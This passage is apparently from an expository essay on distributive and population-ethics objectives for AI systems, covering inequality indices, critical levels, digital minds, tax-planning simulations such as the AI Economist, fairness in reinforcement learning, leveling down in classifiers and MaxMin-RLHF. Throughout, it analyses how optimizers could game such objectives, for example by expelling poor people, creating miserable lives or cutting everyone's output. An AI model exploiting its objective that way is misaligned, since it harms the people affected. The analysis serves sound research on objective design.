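Some philosophers would count every unequal pair of people as bad, and worse the larger the gap, without taking any average. This view is called *negative egalitarianism*. For the four people, the sum of the gaps falls from 280 to 160 if the poorest person is removed, and to 0 when one person or nobody is left. An empty world is then as good as any society of equals. The Gini coefficient is undefined for an empty list because the formula would divide by zero, but if a programmer makes the function return 0 in that case, extinction gets the same score as perfect equality.

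In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* (2013), Arrhenius argues that egalitarians should also value equal pairs, a view he calls *positive egalitarianism*. If the population (10, 20) grows to one person with 10 and 999 people with 20, the number of unequal pairs rises from 1 to 999, but the number of equal pairs rises from 0 to 498,501. Arrhenius thinks the larger population is better in terms of equality. Shlomi Segall disagrees, because the person with 10 is now worse off than 999 others instead of one. Julia Mosquera likewise thinks it matters whether the inequalities all fall on the same person.

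In this case the Gini coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.0005, which matches Arrhenius's judgment. But it also falls, to 0.13, if one more person with 20 joins the original two. That adds one equal pair and one unequal pair, and Arrhenius thinks the new inequality should count for more than the new equality. He also rejects replication invariance, because doubling a population gives twice as many badly off people, each with twice as many people above them, and he thinks this gives an egalitarian more to regret.

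If a measure values equal pairs, an empty world no longer gets the best score, but adding people at the same level always improves the score of a society of equals, so no population size is best. Arrhenius accepts that, on this view, adding people whose lives are worse than nothing might even be better in one respect, though not overall. As with leveling down, that answer is available only if the objective includes values other than equality.

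### Total, average and critical level

Prioritarians can't leave the constant in g to chance. Let w be lifetime welfare, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The objective is then:

W = Σᵢ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)]

The number c is the *critical level*, the welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

If c is 0, every life worth living adds to the total. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Giving priority to the worse off makes the problem more severe. With the square root as g, four people at 100 score 40, so 41 people at 1 are better, whereas under a plain sum of welfare 401 would be needed. A designer who prefers ε = 1 or higher can't set c to 0, because g(0) is then minus infinity.

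Dividing the sum by the number of people stops the constant from affecting the ranking, but then removing anyone whose g(w) is below average raises the score. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean." The average can also rise when someone with a terrible life is born. If everyone is at −100, adding a person at −50 raises the average.

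A positive critical level blocks the repugnant conclusion because lives below c lower the total, even if the people living them are glad to be alive. Suppose c is 10 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, g is a straight line. Adding 100 people at 5 lowers the total by 500, while adding four people at −100 lowers it by only 440, so a system that had to choose between the two would create the four people in misery.

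Maximin is biased against new people for a different reason. Adding someone with a good life at 9 lowers the minimum if everyone else has at least 10, and adding any number of excellent lives can't make up for it. The bias grows when the system can't foresee how lives will go. If people's actual welfare varies as much as the noisy readings did earlier, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimum is about 35 among 10 people, 18 among 1,000 and 1 among a million. Each person has the same prospects at every population size, but a system choosing the size would create only one person because that gives the highest expected minimum.

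The geometric Gini, which gives the worst off most of the weight without ignoring everyone else, does no better. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a version for changing populations that multiplies each person's welfare by β^k and adds up the results, where k is the person's rank from the bottom and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is one half and 20 people are at 100. Adding one person at 99 lowers the score by 0.5, because the newcomer takes the largest weight and halves everyone else's. Adding any number of people at 1,000 afterwards raises the score by less than 0.001. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it "seems crazy."

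### When most people are in the background

These formulas disagree less when the system can affect only a small part of a very large population. Suppose billions of people are split equally among the levels 10, 20, 30 and 100, and the system's choice affects only a handful of others. The Gini welfare function averages the lower amount in random pairs, and almost every pair that includes an affected person also includes someone unaffected. Giving the affected person one more unit raises the pair's lower amount only if the other person has more. That is true of three quarters of these pairs if the affected person has 15, half if they have 25, a quarter if they have 50 and none if they have more than 100.

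The weight on an affected person therefore depends only on that person's own level, since a handful of people can't change the background. A system maximizing the Gini welfare function will then act as if maximizing a prioritarian sum, even though the Gini violates separability. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this holds for a wide range of egalitarian formulas whose penalty for inequality depends smoothly on the distribution. The average becomes a critical-level sum, and Atkinson's equivalent becomes a prioritarian sum with a critical level. The geometric formula is an exception because it approaches a version of leximin, so tiny gains to the worse off can outweigh enormous gains to people only slightly better off.

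Despite the convergence, whoever decides which background population counts is still choosing the critical level. With the four levels above, adding a person raises the average if they have more than 40, the Gini welfare function if they have more than about 30, and the harmonic mean if they have more than 20.7. If the background is a rich country where everyone has 100, all three thresholds become 100. If the background consists mostly of creatures with welfare near zero, adding almost any life worth living raises the average.

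Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is huge. About 100 billion humans have ever lived and, on deliberately low assumptions, more than 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Even when they weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, treating all non-human mammals as mice, they get the equivalent of more than 10¹³ humans. Their guess that this population's average welfare is close to zero is much more speculative.

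They use a choice between two policies to show how much can depend on the number of people neither policy affects. One policy raises the welfare of 10 billion living people from 1 to 1.5. The other raises the chance, now 50%, that 10¹⁷ future people will exist with an average welfare of 2. If the average includes only the people these policies affect, a system maximizing expected average welfare should choose the second policy only if it raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points. If the average also includes 10¹³ other people with zero welfare, an increase of about 1 in 8,000 is enough. With 10²⁰ others, which might be the right number if the universe contains many other civilizations, an increase of 1 in 40 million is enough.

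### Where to draw the boundary

Most designers first draw the boundary of the population around a country. Suppose three residents have incomes of 20, 30 and 100, and a foreigner with an income of 5 moves in and earns 10. No one is worse off, and the migrant's income has doubled. But the country's Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.44, its minimum income falls from 20 to 10, and its harmonic mean falls from 32.1 to 20.7. If the objective had included the migrant from the start, the harmonic mean would have risen from 13.6 to 20.7.

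Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest treating migrants as if they had exactly a poverty-line income in the years they spend elsewhere. That would stop their foreign incomes from affecting the measure, but a system could still lower measured poverty by expelling poor people, because their years below the line would then be counted as years on it. Moving a border can also distort a measure. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France, one of the indices that Baland and colleagues propose became too high for France for decades, because the French figures still included the region's past deaths but no longer included its living people. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when unhappy users quit a software service, or when a school can move a weak pupil into a category that its target doesn't cover.

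Another boundary is in time. Tarsney and Thomas show that two planners can work against each other if both ignore the past, because no decision can change it, and average only over present and future people. The first planner creates either a person at 0, who will die before the second planner acts, or a person at −1, who will live later. The second then creates either one person at 6 or three people at 5. If the first planner chooses the person at 0, the second no longer counts that person and creates the one at 6, so the first planner's average is 3. If the first planner chooses the person at −1, the second gets a better average from three people at 5, and the first planner's average is 3.5. The first planner therefore creates the worse life, although both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. An AI system that recalculates its objective each year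 for whoever is then alive could work against its own later decisions in the same way.

The designer also has to choose how to weight animals. Counting a mouse as one welfare subject lets mice dominate almost any average, while counting it in proportion to its cortical neurons makes it worth about 1/2,900 of a human. Tarsney and Thomas note that weights like these conflict with the ideal of giving every individual equal consideration, but leaving animals out gives them a weight of zero.

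If there were digital minds, computer programs with welfare, a system could change the population's size in seconds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that mass-produced digital minds might together gain vast benefits from few resources, and that some might individually benefit far more than any human could. They warn that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting their interests could be disastrous for humanity.

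Suppose a system can divide 400 units of computing capacity among any number of digital minds, and each mind's welfare equals the number of units it gets.

| Objective | Minds created | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, minimized | Any number | Equal shares |
| Average welfare or maximin | 1 | 400 |
| Sum of √w | As many as possible | Close to 0 |
| Sum of √w − √10 (critical level of 10) | 10 | 40 |
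| Sum of −1/w | None | – |

Under the sum of square roots, one mind with 400 units scores 20, while 10,000 minds with 0.04 units each together score 2,000. If humans depended on the same 400 units, they would get the same tiny share as every copy. A critical level, c, limits how many minds it is best to create. With the square root as g, the best population is always the one in which each mind gets four times c, so the choice of c determines both how many minds exist and how well they live.

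Easy copying would also let outsiders influence a system whose objective isn't separable. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy want to maximize total welfare, while we in the Milky Way want to maximize the average. The Andromedans breed quintillions of small animals with welfare near zero and send us proof. Our critical level drops to almost zero, and from then on we act nearly as the Andromedans would wish. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that anyone could do this on a galactic scale if the background population is already large enough. But if an AI system's objective covers only the users of one service, a few million digital minds with bland lives might be enough, provided the service counts them as users.

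## Simulated economies and reinforcement learning

Most of the failures described so far come from arithmetic, theorems or imagined cases, but researchers have also trained software to maximize distributive objectives in simulated economies. They mostly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. In some of these economies the inhabitants are also learning programs, so they can respond to a new tax by working less or avoiding it.

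### The AI Economist

In the best-known example, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a tax planner for a small artificial world. Four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill, and every action costs labor. An agent with C coins who has done L units of labor has utility:

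u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of a year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year the simulator collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents. The planner can see what agents own and what they earned the year before, but not how skilled they are.

The agents learn to maximize their own utility under the taxes they face, while the planner learns which taxes give the best results once the agents have adapted. Training both at once is unstable because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do, and agents who face high taxes early in training may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore began without taxes and gradually introduced the utility penalty for labor. They then trained for another billion steps with taxes, starting with very random rates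 and a low cap on them, so that the agents had experienced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimize.

They tried two objectives. The one they call utilitarian is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with each agent's weight proportional to 1/C. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is 1 − G, rescaled.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the marginal tax rate at each income level to:

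τ = (1 − v)/(1 − v + a·s)

Here v is the average weight the planner gives to people above that income, a is larger when few people earn much more than that income, and s is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to taxes. With four agents, the learned taxes scored over 12% higher than Saez's on equality times productivity and over 8% higher on the utilitarian objective. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. In a much simpler economy, where a hundred agents each make one decision, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula gives.

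The formula does worse in the richer world because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were below that bracket. The most skilled agent was buying less wood and stone from them. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If v is 0.25 and a is 2, that difference cuts the recommended rate from 30% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues gave the formula its best-performing elasticity in the comparisons, so the gains don't come from a poor estimate.

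In the four-agent world, high earners learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years. The learned rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low just above that. If the rate were 60% in that range and 10% everywhere else, an agent who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 153 in total, while one who earned nothing in the first year and 320 in the second would pay 92.5. The planner still outperformed the other tax systems. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a schedule modeled on US federal rates, which rise with income.

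The two objectives led to similar tax schedules with four agents, but with ten agents the schedules diverged, and taxes were lower overall under equality times productivity. On maps divided by water, a planner trained on equality times productivity taxed the 204–510 bracket less than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled agents lived on the side with more resources, and more otherwise. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain these schedules intuitively, which would be a serious drawback for a government that had to defend them.

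### A zero weight for the richest agent

Written out, the equality-times-productivity objective is:

W = [1 − N/(N − 1) · G] · S

S is the total number of coins and N is the number of agents. The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one agent has everything. Subramanian suggested the same rescaling for comparing populations of different sizes, but it has a side effect when used in an objective.

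Rank the agents from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N). From the Gini rank weights derived earlier, N·S·(1 − G) = Σₖ [2(N − k) + 1]·xₖ. The objective equals [N·S·(1 − G) − S]/(N − 1), and subtracting S takes 1 off the term in brackets at every rank:

W = Σₖ [2(N − k)/(N − 1)]·xₖ

The richest agent has k = N, so its weight is zero. For the four people with 10, 20, 30 and 100, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, and the score is 66.7. If the richest person has 30 instead of 100, the score is still 66.7, although the total has fallen from 160 to 90. Among objectives of the form mean × (1 − λG), this one has the largest λ for which destroying some of the richest person's income does not raise the score. If 90% of any transfer were lost, a system maximizing this score would still take 70 from the richest person to give 7 to the poorest.

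This is a calculation from the published formula, and Zheng and colleagues don't report a planner that stopped the richest agent from working. Doing so could indirectly lower the planner's objective, since that agent's taxes pay for transfers and its purchases support the others. In the four-agent world, transfers from the most skilled agent were 46% larger than under the other tax systems. But under this objective, these are the only two reasons to let the richest agent work, and neither would apply to a rich person who doesn't trade and whose income the planner can't tax.

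The objective also leaves out labor. If a change in taxes makes a poor agent work much longer for slightly more coin, the score can rise even though the agent is worse off by its own utility function.

The utilitarian objective counts labor, but if the system updates its weights as coin changes, the score can fall when one person gains and nobody is harmed. Leaving labor aside, the four people score 11.43. If the richest person's amount rises from 100 to 1,000, the score falls to 11.05, because the person with the highest utility now has a smaller share of the weight.

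### Economies of language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained agents with 100 simulated workers, all run by a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker has a prompt describing a job, an age and opinions about tax, and a skill level drawn from US census data. The planner, also a language model, reads a record of past tax schedules and their scores and proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket.

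The planner raised the welfare score by 93% relative to current US federal rates. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by trying variations on the rates, raised it by 114%. According to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule also scored higher in a second experiment with three brackets. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking from a different simulation, in which a language-model planner did best of four tax systems, including Saez's.

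The percentages are hard to interpret because the score adds up uᵢ/zᵢ, each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax. If the four people pay no tax and we again ignore labor, they score 2.21 with η = 0.23, the value used in the AI Economist. Doubling everyone's income lowers the score to 1.97, so the formula violates even weak Pareto and can reward taxes that discourage work. Karten and colleagues found that the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable, so their planner doesn't seem to have exploited this.

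One version of the simulation also subtracts a penalty from the utility of any worker who is dissatisfied with the taxes. In one example, an entrepreneur was satisfied because it kept 68% of its next dollar and its target was 65%. The researchers set the penalty so that a worker loses half its utility when taxes are one bracket away from what it wants. A planner can therefore raise the score by cutting taxes for whoever objects to them most.

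Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Raphael Koster and others have run a voting experiment with real people.

### Training directly on a welfare function

Researchers have trained reinforcement learning systems directly on welfare functions since at least 2020, when Umer Siddique and others used a generalized Gini function. The objective combines the *returns* from each run, which are the total rewards for each user or goal. A popular choice is Nash welfare, the product of the returns, which ranks outcomes the same way as the geometric mean and corresponds to alpha fairness with α = 1.

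Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, trained a system to reach three goals in a maze, using only 300 recorded random walks. When it maximized the total return, it headed for the nearest goal. The total was 0.086, and Jain's index, (ΣR)²/(nΣR²), which is 1 at perfect equality, was 0.500. When it maximized Nash welfare, it visited all three goals about equally. The index rose to 0.996, and the total fell by about 5%, to 0.082. On simulated robots, the system's Nash welfare roughly matched or exceeded the best results of three rival methods, even though the researchers tried many sets of weights for each rival.

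Results elsewhere are less consistent. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, in a world with four crops that regrow at different speeds. They trained each algorithm on the total harvest and, separately, on a generalized Gini function. They also used an extra network to steer the systems trained on the total harvest toward the Gini objective at deployment. Each cell in the table gives the total reward, then the reward from the least harvested crop.

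| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Trained on generalized Gini | Steered at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 483 / 52 | 804 / 0.03 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 614 / 0.00 | 695 / 0.02 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 619 / 0.05 | 639 / 0.22 |

Only PPO trained on the Gini function gave the worst-off crop a substantial amount. A2C failed because of its search rather than the formula. Under the standard Gini weights, PPO's result would score at least 84 and A2C's only 38, so a better optimizer would have found something like PPO's result. The two steered systems built on PPO and A2C still took about 90% of their reward from a single crop. An objective designed to protect the worst off may do nothing for them if training gets stuck at a poor solution.

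These experiments also show that an inequality index and a welfare function can rank methods differently. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compared three new methods with three existing ones on a grid containing gold, gems and stones. Two of the existing methods had low inequality between resources but collected little of anything. Of the three new methods, the one with the highest inequality also had the highest Gini welfare, because it collected more.

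Nash welfare can have a similar effect when researchers use it to choose among trained systems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that in a game about harvesting a common resource, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made agents equal by cutting their production, which the paper calls the metric's failure mode. Because Nash welfare respects the Pareto principle, at least one agent must have had more than under each rejected setting, so this can't be pure leveling down. The metric worked well in another game, about cleaning a river. Choosing by Nash welfare instead of total harvest raised Nash welfare from 65 to 270 and lowered the harvest from 1,405 apples to 1,353.

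*LEMUR* (2026), which trains systems on conflicting preferences from several teachers, uses generalized Gini welfare only to report results. It treats the choice of welfare function as a normative question and leaves it open.

### Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns

Designers of reinforcement learning systems also have to choose between an ex post objective, *expected welfare*, and an ex ante one, the *welfare of expected returns*. The same choice determines whether Diamond's coin toss counts as an improvement. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the users' returns. One action gives 1 to user A and 4 to user B, and another gives 3 to A and 1 to B.

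Expected welfare is log 4 for the first action and log 3 for the second, so the system maximizes it by always choosing the first. The welfare of expected returns is highest if the system chooses at random, taking the first action with probability 7/12. A then expects 1.83 and B expects 2.75, and the product is 5.04, compared with 4 if the system always takes the first action. The contrast is sharper under maximin. If the system takes the first action 40% of the time, both users expect 2.2, but in every run one of them gets only 1.

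Researchers are divided over which objective to use:

- Kim and colleagues use expected returns and treat expected welfare as a lower bound on their objective, since averaging before applying a concave formula never gives a lower value.
- Pardeshi and colleagues do the same, partly because expected utilities match what people get on average if the system repeats an allocation policy many times.
- Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, choose expected welfare. They study how many questions a chatbot should ask before producing something, and a user experiences one particular answer rather than an average over possible answers. They prove that randomizing never helps under this objective.
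- *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) also favors the welfare of what actually happens, though it takes the geometric mean over successive rounds instead of over people. A reward of zero in any round then makes the whole score zero.

Designers can choose between the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare without noticing. In the crop experiment, Siddique and colleagues argue that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. To make the problem solvable, they add each user's accumulated reward to what the system observes, and reward the system for every increase in welfare. They prove that these rewards add up to expected welfare. They describe the two objectives as equivalent, but in general that holds only when the returns don't vary by chance.

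Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result that makes the choice of formula almost irrelevant for a platform, such as a taxi service, whose participants are interchangeable. Randomly reassigning participants' roles under any policy gives everyone the average expected return, and this can't lower the value of a concave formula. When all expected returns are equal, the Gini welfare function, Atkinson's equivalent and the minimum all equal the mean. The platform can therefore maximize the average return, provided its policy doesn't depend on participants' identities.

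However, a single lottery that gave one driver all the good trips for life would also pass this test, since every driver would have the same chance of winning. The welfare of expected returns is easiest to defend when the system repeats its decisions often and luck evens out, as it may with taxi trips, and much harder to defend when the system allocates a kidney or a house.

Park and colleagues give a clear example of what inequality aversion changes in practice. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to study how many preferences a system should ask about before guessing the rest. Each question reduced utility by 0.3, and each wrong guess reduced it by 1. With no inequality aversion, the best number of questions was 4, which served people with common tastes well. The best number rose to 9 at an aversion of 5 and to all 10 at an aversion of 10.

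In the theoretical model, where a question carries the same penalty as a wrong guess, the best number of questions can rise at first as concern for the worst off grows, but it eventually falls to zero. However many questions the system asks, some possible user disagrees with every remaining guess and ends up with a utility of zero, so under maximin the answers don't help. Greater concern for the worst off can therefore lead a system to ask more questions or to stop asking, depending on the penalty for each question.

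### What the simulators leave out

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, and that its algorithms are brittle and sensitive to their settings. Zheng and colleagues say that their tax policies are not ready for real-world use. Their main simulated economy has at most ten agents. Karten and colleagues simulate a hundred workers, but the workers' skills never change. In several of the fairness experiments, nobody's welfare is at stake, because the "users" are crops, gemstones or a robot's speed and energy use.

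The simulators also limit how an objective can go wrong. The planner in the AI Economist can only set tax rates, choosing one of 21 rates for each of seven brackets every year (about 1.8 billion possible schedules). It can't destroy coins directly, alter the records or change who lives in the world. If it could expel the poorest of the four people, its equality-times-productivity score would rise from 66.7 to 70.

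## Classifiers and language models trained for equality or for the worst off

Banks and hospitals already use classifiers to make decisions about people. Developers often adjust a classifier until some rate is the same for each group, such as men and women. *Demographic parity* equalizes the rate of positive decisions, and *equal opportunity* equalizes *recall*, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Like an inequality index, neither rule distinguishes equally good results from equally bad ones. A cancer test satisfies equal opportunity whether it finds 90% of cancers in each group or only 10%.

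### Why equal rates lead to leveling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the danger with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Its recall is lower for Black patients than for white patients. The developers first change the labels of the Black patients it is least sure about from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, and the developers stop when any more false alarms would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk. By then they have done everything they can for the Black patients, so this last change misses more cancers among white patients without helping anyone.

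Few developers would choose to do this, but software does it for them when they ask for the highest accuracy compatible with equal recall. Suppose the system's probabilities are accurate, and it labels patients high risk if their probability of cancer, p, is above 50%, which minimizes errors. Labeling someone below that threshold as high risk adds 1 − 2p expected errors and finds p expected cancers. Labeling someone above it as low risk adds 2p − 1 expected errors and misses p expected cancers. Near 50% both changes are almost free, so the cheapest way to close a gap is to raise recall in one group and lower it in the other. If the two groups have the same number of cancers, the thresholds that equalize recall with the fewest errors satisfy:

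1/p₁ + 1/p₂ = 4

If the threshold for Black patients is 40%, the threshold for white patients is 67%, so the system labels a white patient with a 60% chance of cancer as low risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that moving the groups' thresholds in opposite directions is optimal when the probabilities are accurate.

The missed cancers do have a benefit, since closing the recall gap only by lowering one group's threshold would cause more false alarms. But plain accuracy weights false alarms and missed cancers equally, which is clearly wrong in screening. Counting a missed cancer as five times as bad as a false alarm lowers the starting threshold from 50% to 17%, but the equal-recall rule still raises one group's threshold from there and lowers the other's.

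### Leveling down in tests and in use

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset of adults' incomes. In separate runs, they required men and women to have equal rates of positive decisions, equal recall, and equal accuracy on negative cases. Each time, the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit had the same effect. Fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, so readers can't see whether any group's rate got worse.

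At least one group gained in those tests, but Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that in image recognition often neither group did. They tested existing fairness methods on a collection of celebrity photographs. Compared with an ordinary network, every method lowered accuracy for both sexes, and all but one lowered recall.

Their explanation is that large networks learn to label their training images almost perfectly. Training error is then near zero for every group, so a rule that equalizes error rates has almost nothing to correct. On new images, a fairness method can still narrow the gap between groups by making the network less accurate, because a network that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for every group.

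Zietlow and colleagues' own method adds synthetic images to the training data. With 10,000 real images, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in recall between the sexes widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would have rejected the more accurate one. Recall also matters, though, and the method lowered it in their main comparison.

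Later work has confirmed leveling down but narrowed the claim. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested four methods on prediction tasks built from US census data. One sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize both recall and false alarm rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. But an auditor who checked accuracy would have rejected nearly all the cases where it narrowed a gap, because accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of them. When the other three methods narrowed a gap by race or sex, they made things worse for some combination of the two 47% of the time, compared with 55% for rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed.

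A legal settlement gives an example from a deployed system. In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over alleged discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to bring each ad's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement measures the mismatch as:

½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over groups. If half of the eligible audience is male but only 40% of an ad's views go to men, the mismatch is 0.1. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, note that the formula uses only shares, so Meta can comply by showing an ad to fewer people. It also counts views instead of people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women can make up for reaching too few women. In paired tests with real ads, Meta's system reduced the mismatch but raised the cost per person reached, so a fixed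 budget reached fewer people. The researchers then tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so Meta could have avoided the loss of reach.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates leveling down from losses that scarcity makes unavoidable, as when a university has a fixed number of scholarships and can give one group more only by giving another fewer. Leveling down can occur even with a measure that favors the worst off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that a developer might apply such a measure within each group and then require it to be equal across groups, which could leave every group's worst-off members worse off. The usual remedy is to require a minimum rate for each group instead of equality, such as the recall of at least 0.7 that the toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) enforces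 in one example.

### Minimax training

A designer can also train for the group with the highest error rate. This is *minimax fairness*, or maximin applied to accuracy. It chooses the classifier f that achieves:

min over f of max over groups a of P(f is wrong | a)

This objective is sensitive to noise and, like maximin, gives no weight to anyone above the minimum. If one group's labels are coin tosses, its error rate is 50% whatever the classifier does, so a classifier that is wrong about half of everyone else scores as well as one that is right about all of them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes a version that rules this out by also requiring that no group's accuracy can be raised without lowering another's.

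Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on data held out from training, gathering more data on the group with the most errors, retraining, and repeating. Their automated version generates synthetic images of that group. They tried it on four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the feature the classifier was meant to detect, such as eyeglasses. With 160,000 images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

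A designer also has to choose what counts as an error. If the objective is to maximize the lowest recall in any group, a classifier can get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time.

Group-robust training applies the same idea to language models. In 2024, Shyam Ramesh and others proposed a method that gives more weight in training to the groups the model currently fits worst. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) observe in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a group may be far from the best result it could have had even if it is not the worst off.

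### MaxMin-RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns a score r for each answer so that the probability of someone choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is:

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A single reward model for everyone effectively averages people's preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can serve a minority. With two simulated groups of equal size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance.

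Their alternative has four steps:

1. Set up a separate reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate each group's average reward from the language model's current answers.
4. Train the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 3.

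They tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a small language model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the users and judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that beat the original model's, according to the first group and then the second.

| Simulated users | One reward model, groups 10:1 | One reward model, groups 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
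| Second pair | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third pair | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin raises the minority's score by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model trained on lopsided data, without lowering the majority's. But MaxMin's reward models were trained on an even mix of users, so it is fairer to compare them with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix. In that comparison, the same group gains only 2 to 8 points, on a test of 50 prompts.

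Separate reward models may help even without the maximin step. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation with 60 artificial raters, in which splitting the reward model raised its accuracy for all three groups, by 7 to 33 points. Most of this improvement does not show up in the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, which fell only from 15.9 to 9.6 points because the group that had been best served gained least and became the worst served.

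### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin can end up relying on the reward model with the least data. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons its members supply, so a model trained on 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one trained on all of it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reduces this problem by using everyone's data to learn features that all groups share. Each group's own data is then needed only to estimate how much weight the group puts on each feature.

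The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the model writes film reviews for a majority that wants short reviews and a minority that mainly wants positive ones. In the other, it solves school math problems for a majority that wants brief solutions and a minority that wants detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
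|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Shared features help most when the minority is small. In the math task, MaxMin does better once the minority supplies 15% of the data, perhaps because the shared features blur a real difference between the groups. Neither method comes close to the score possible when the true rewards are known.

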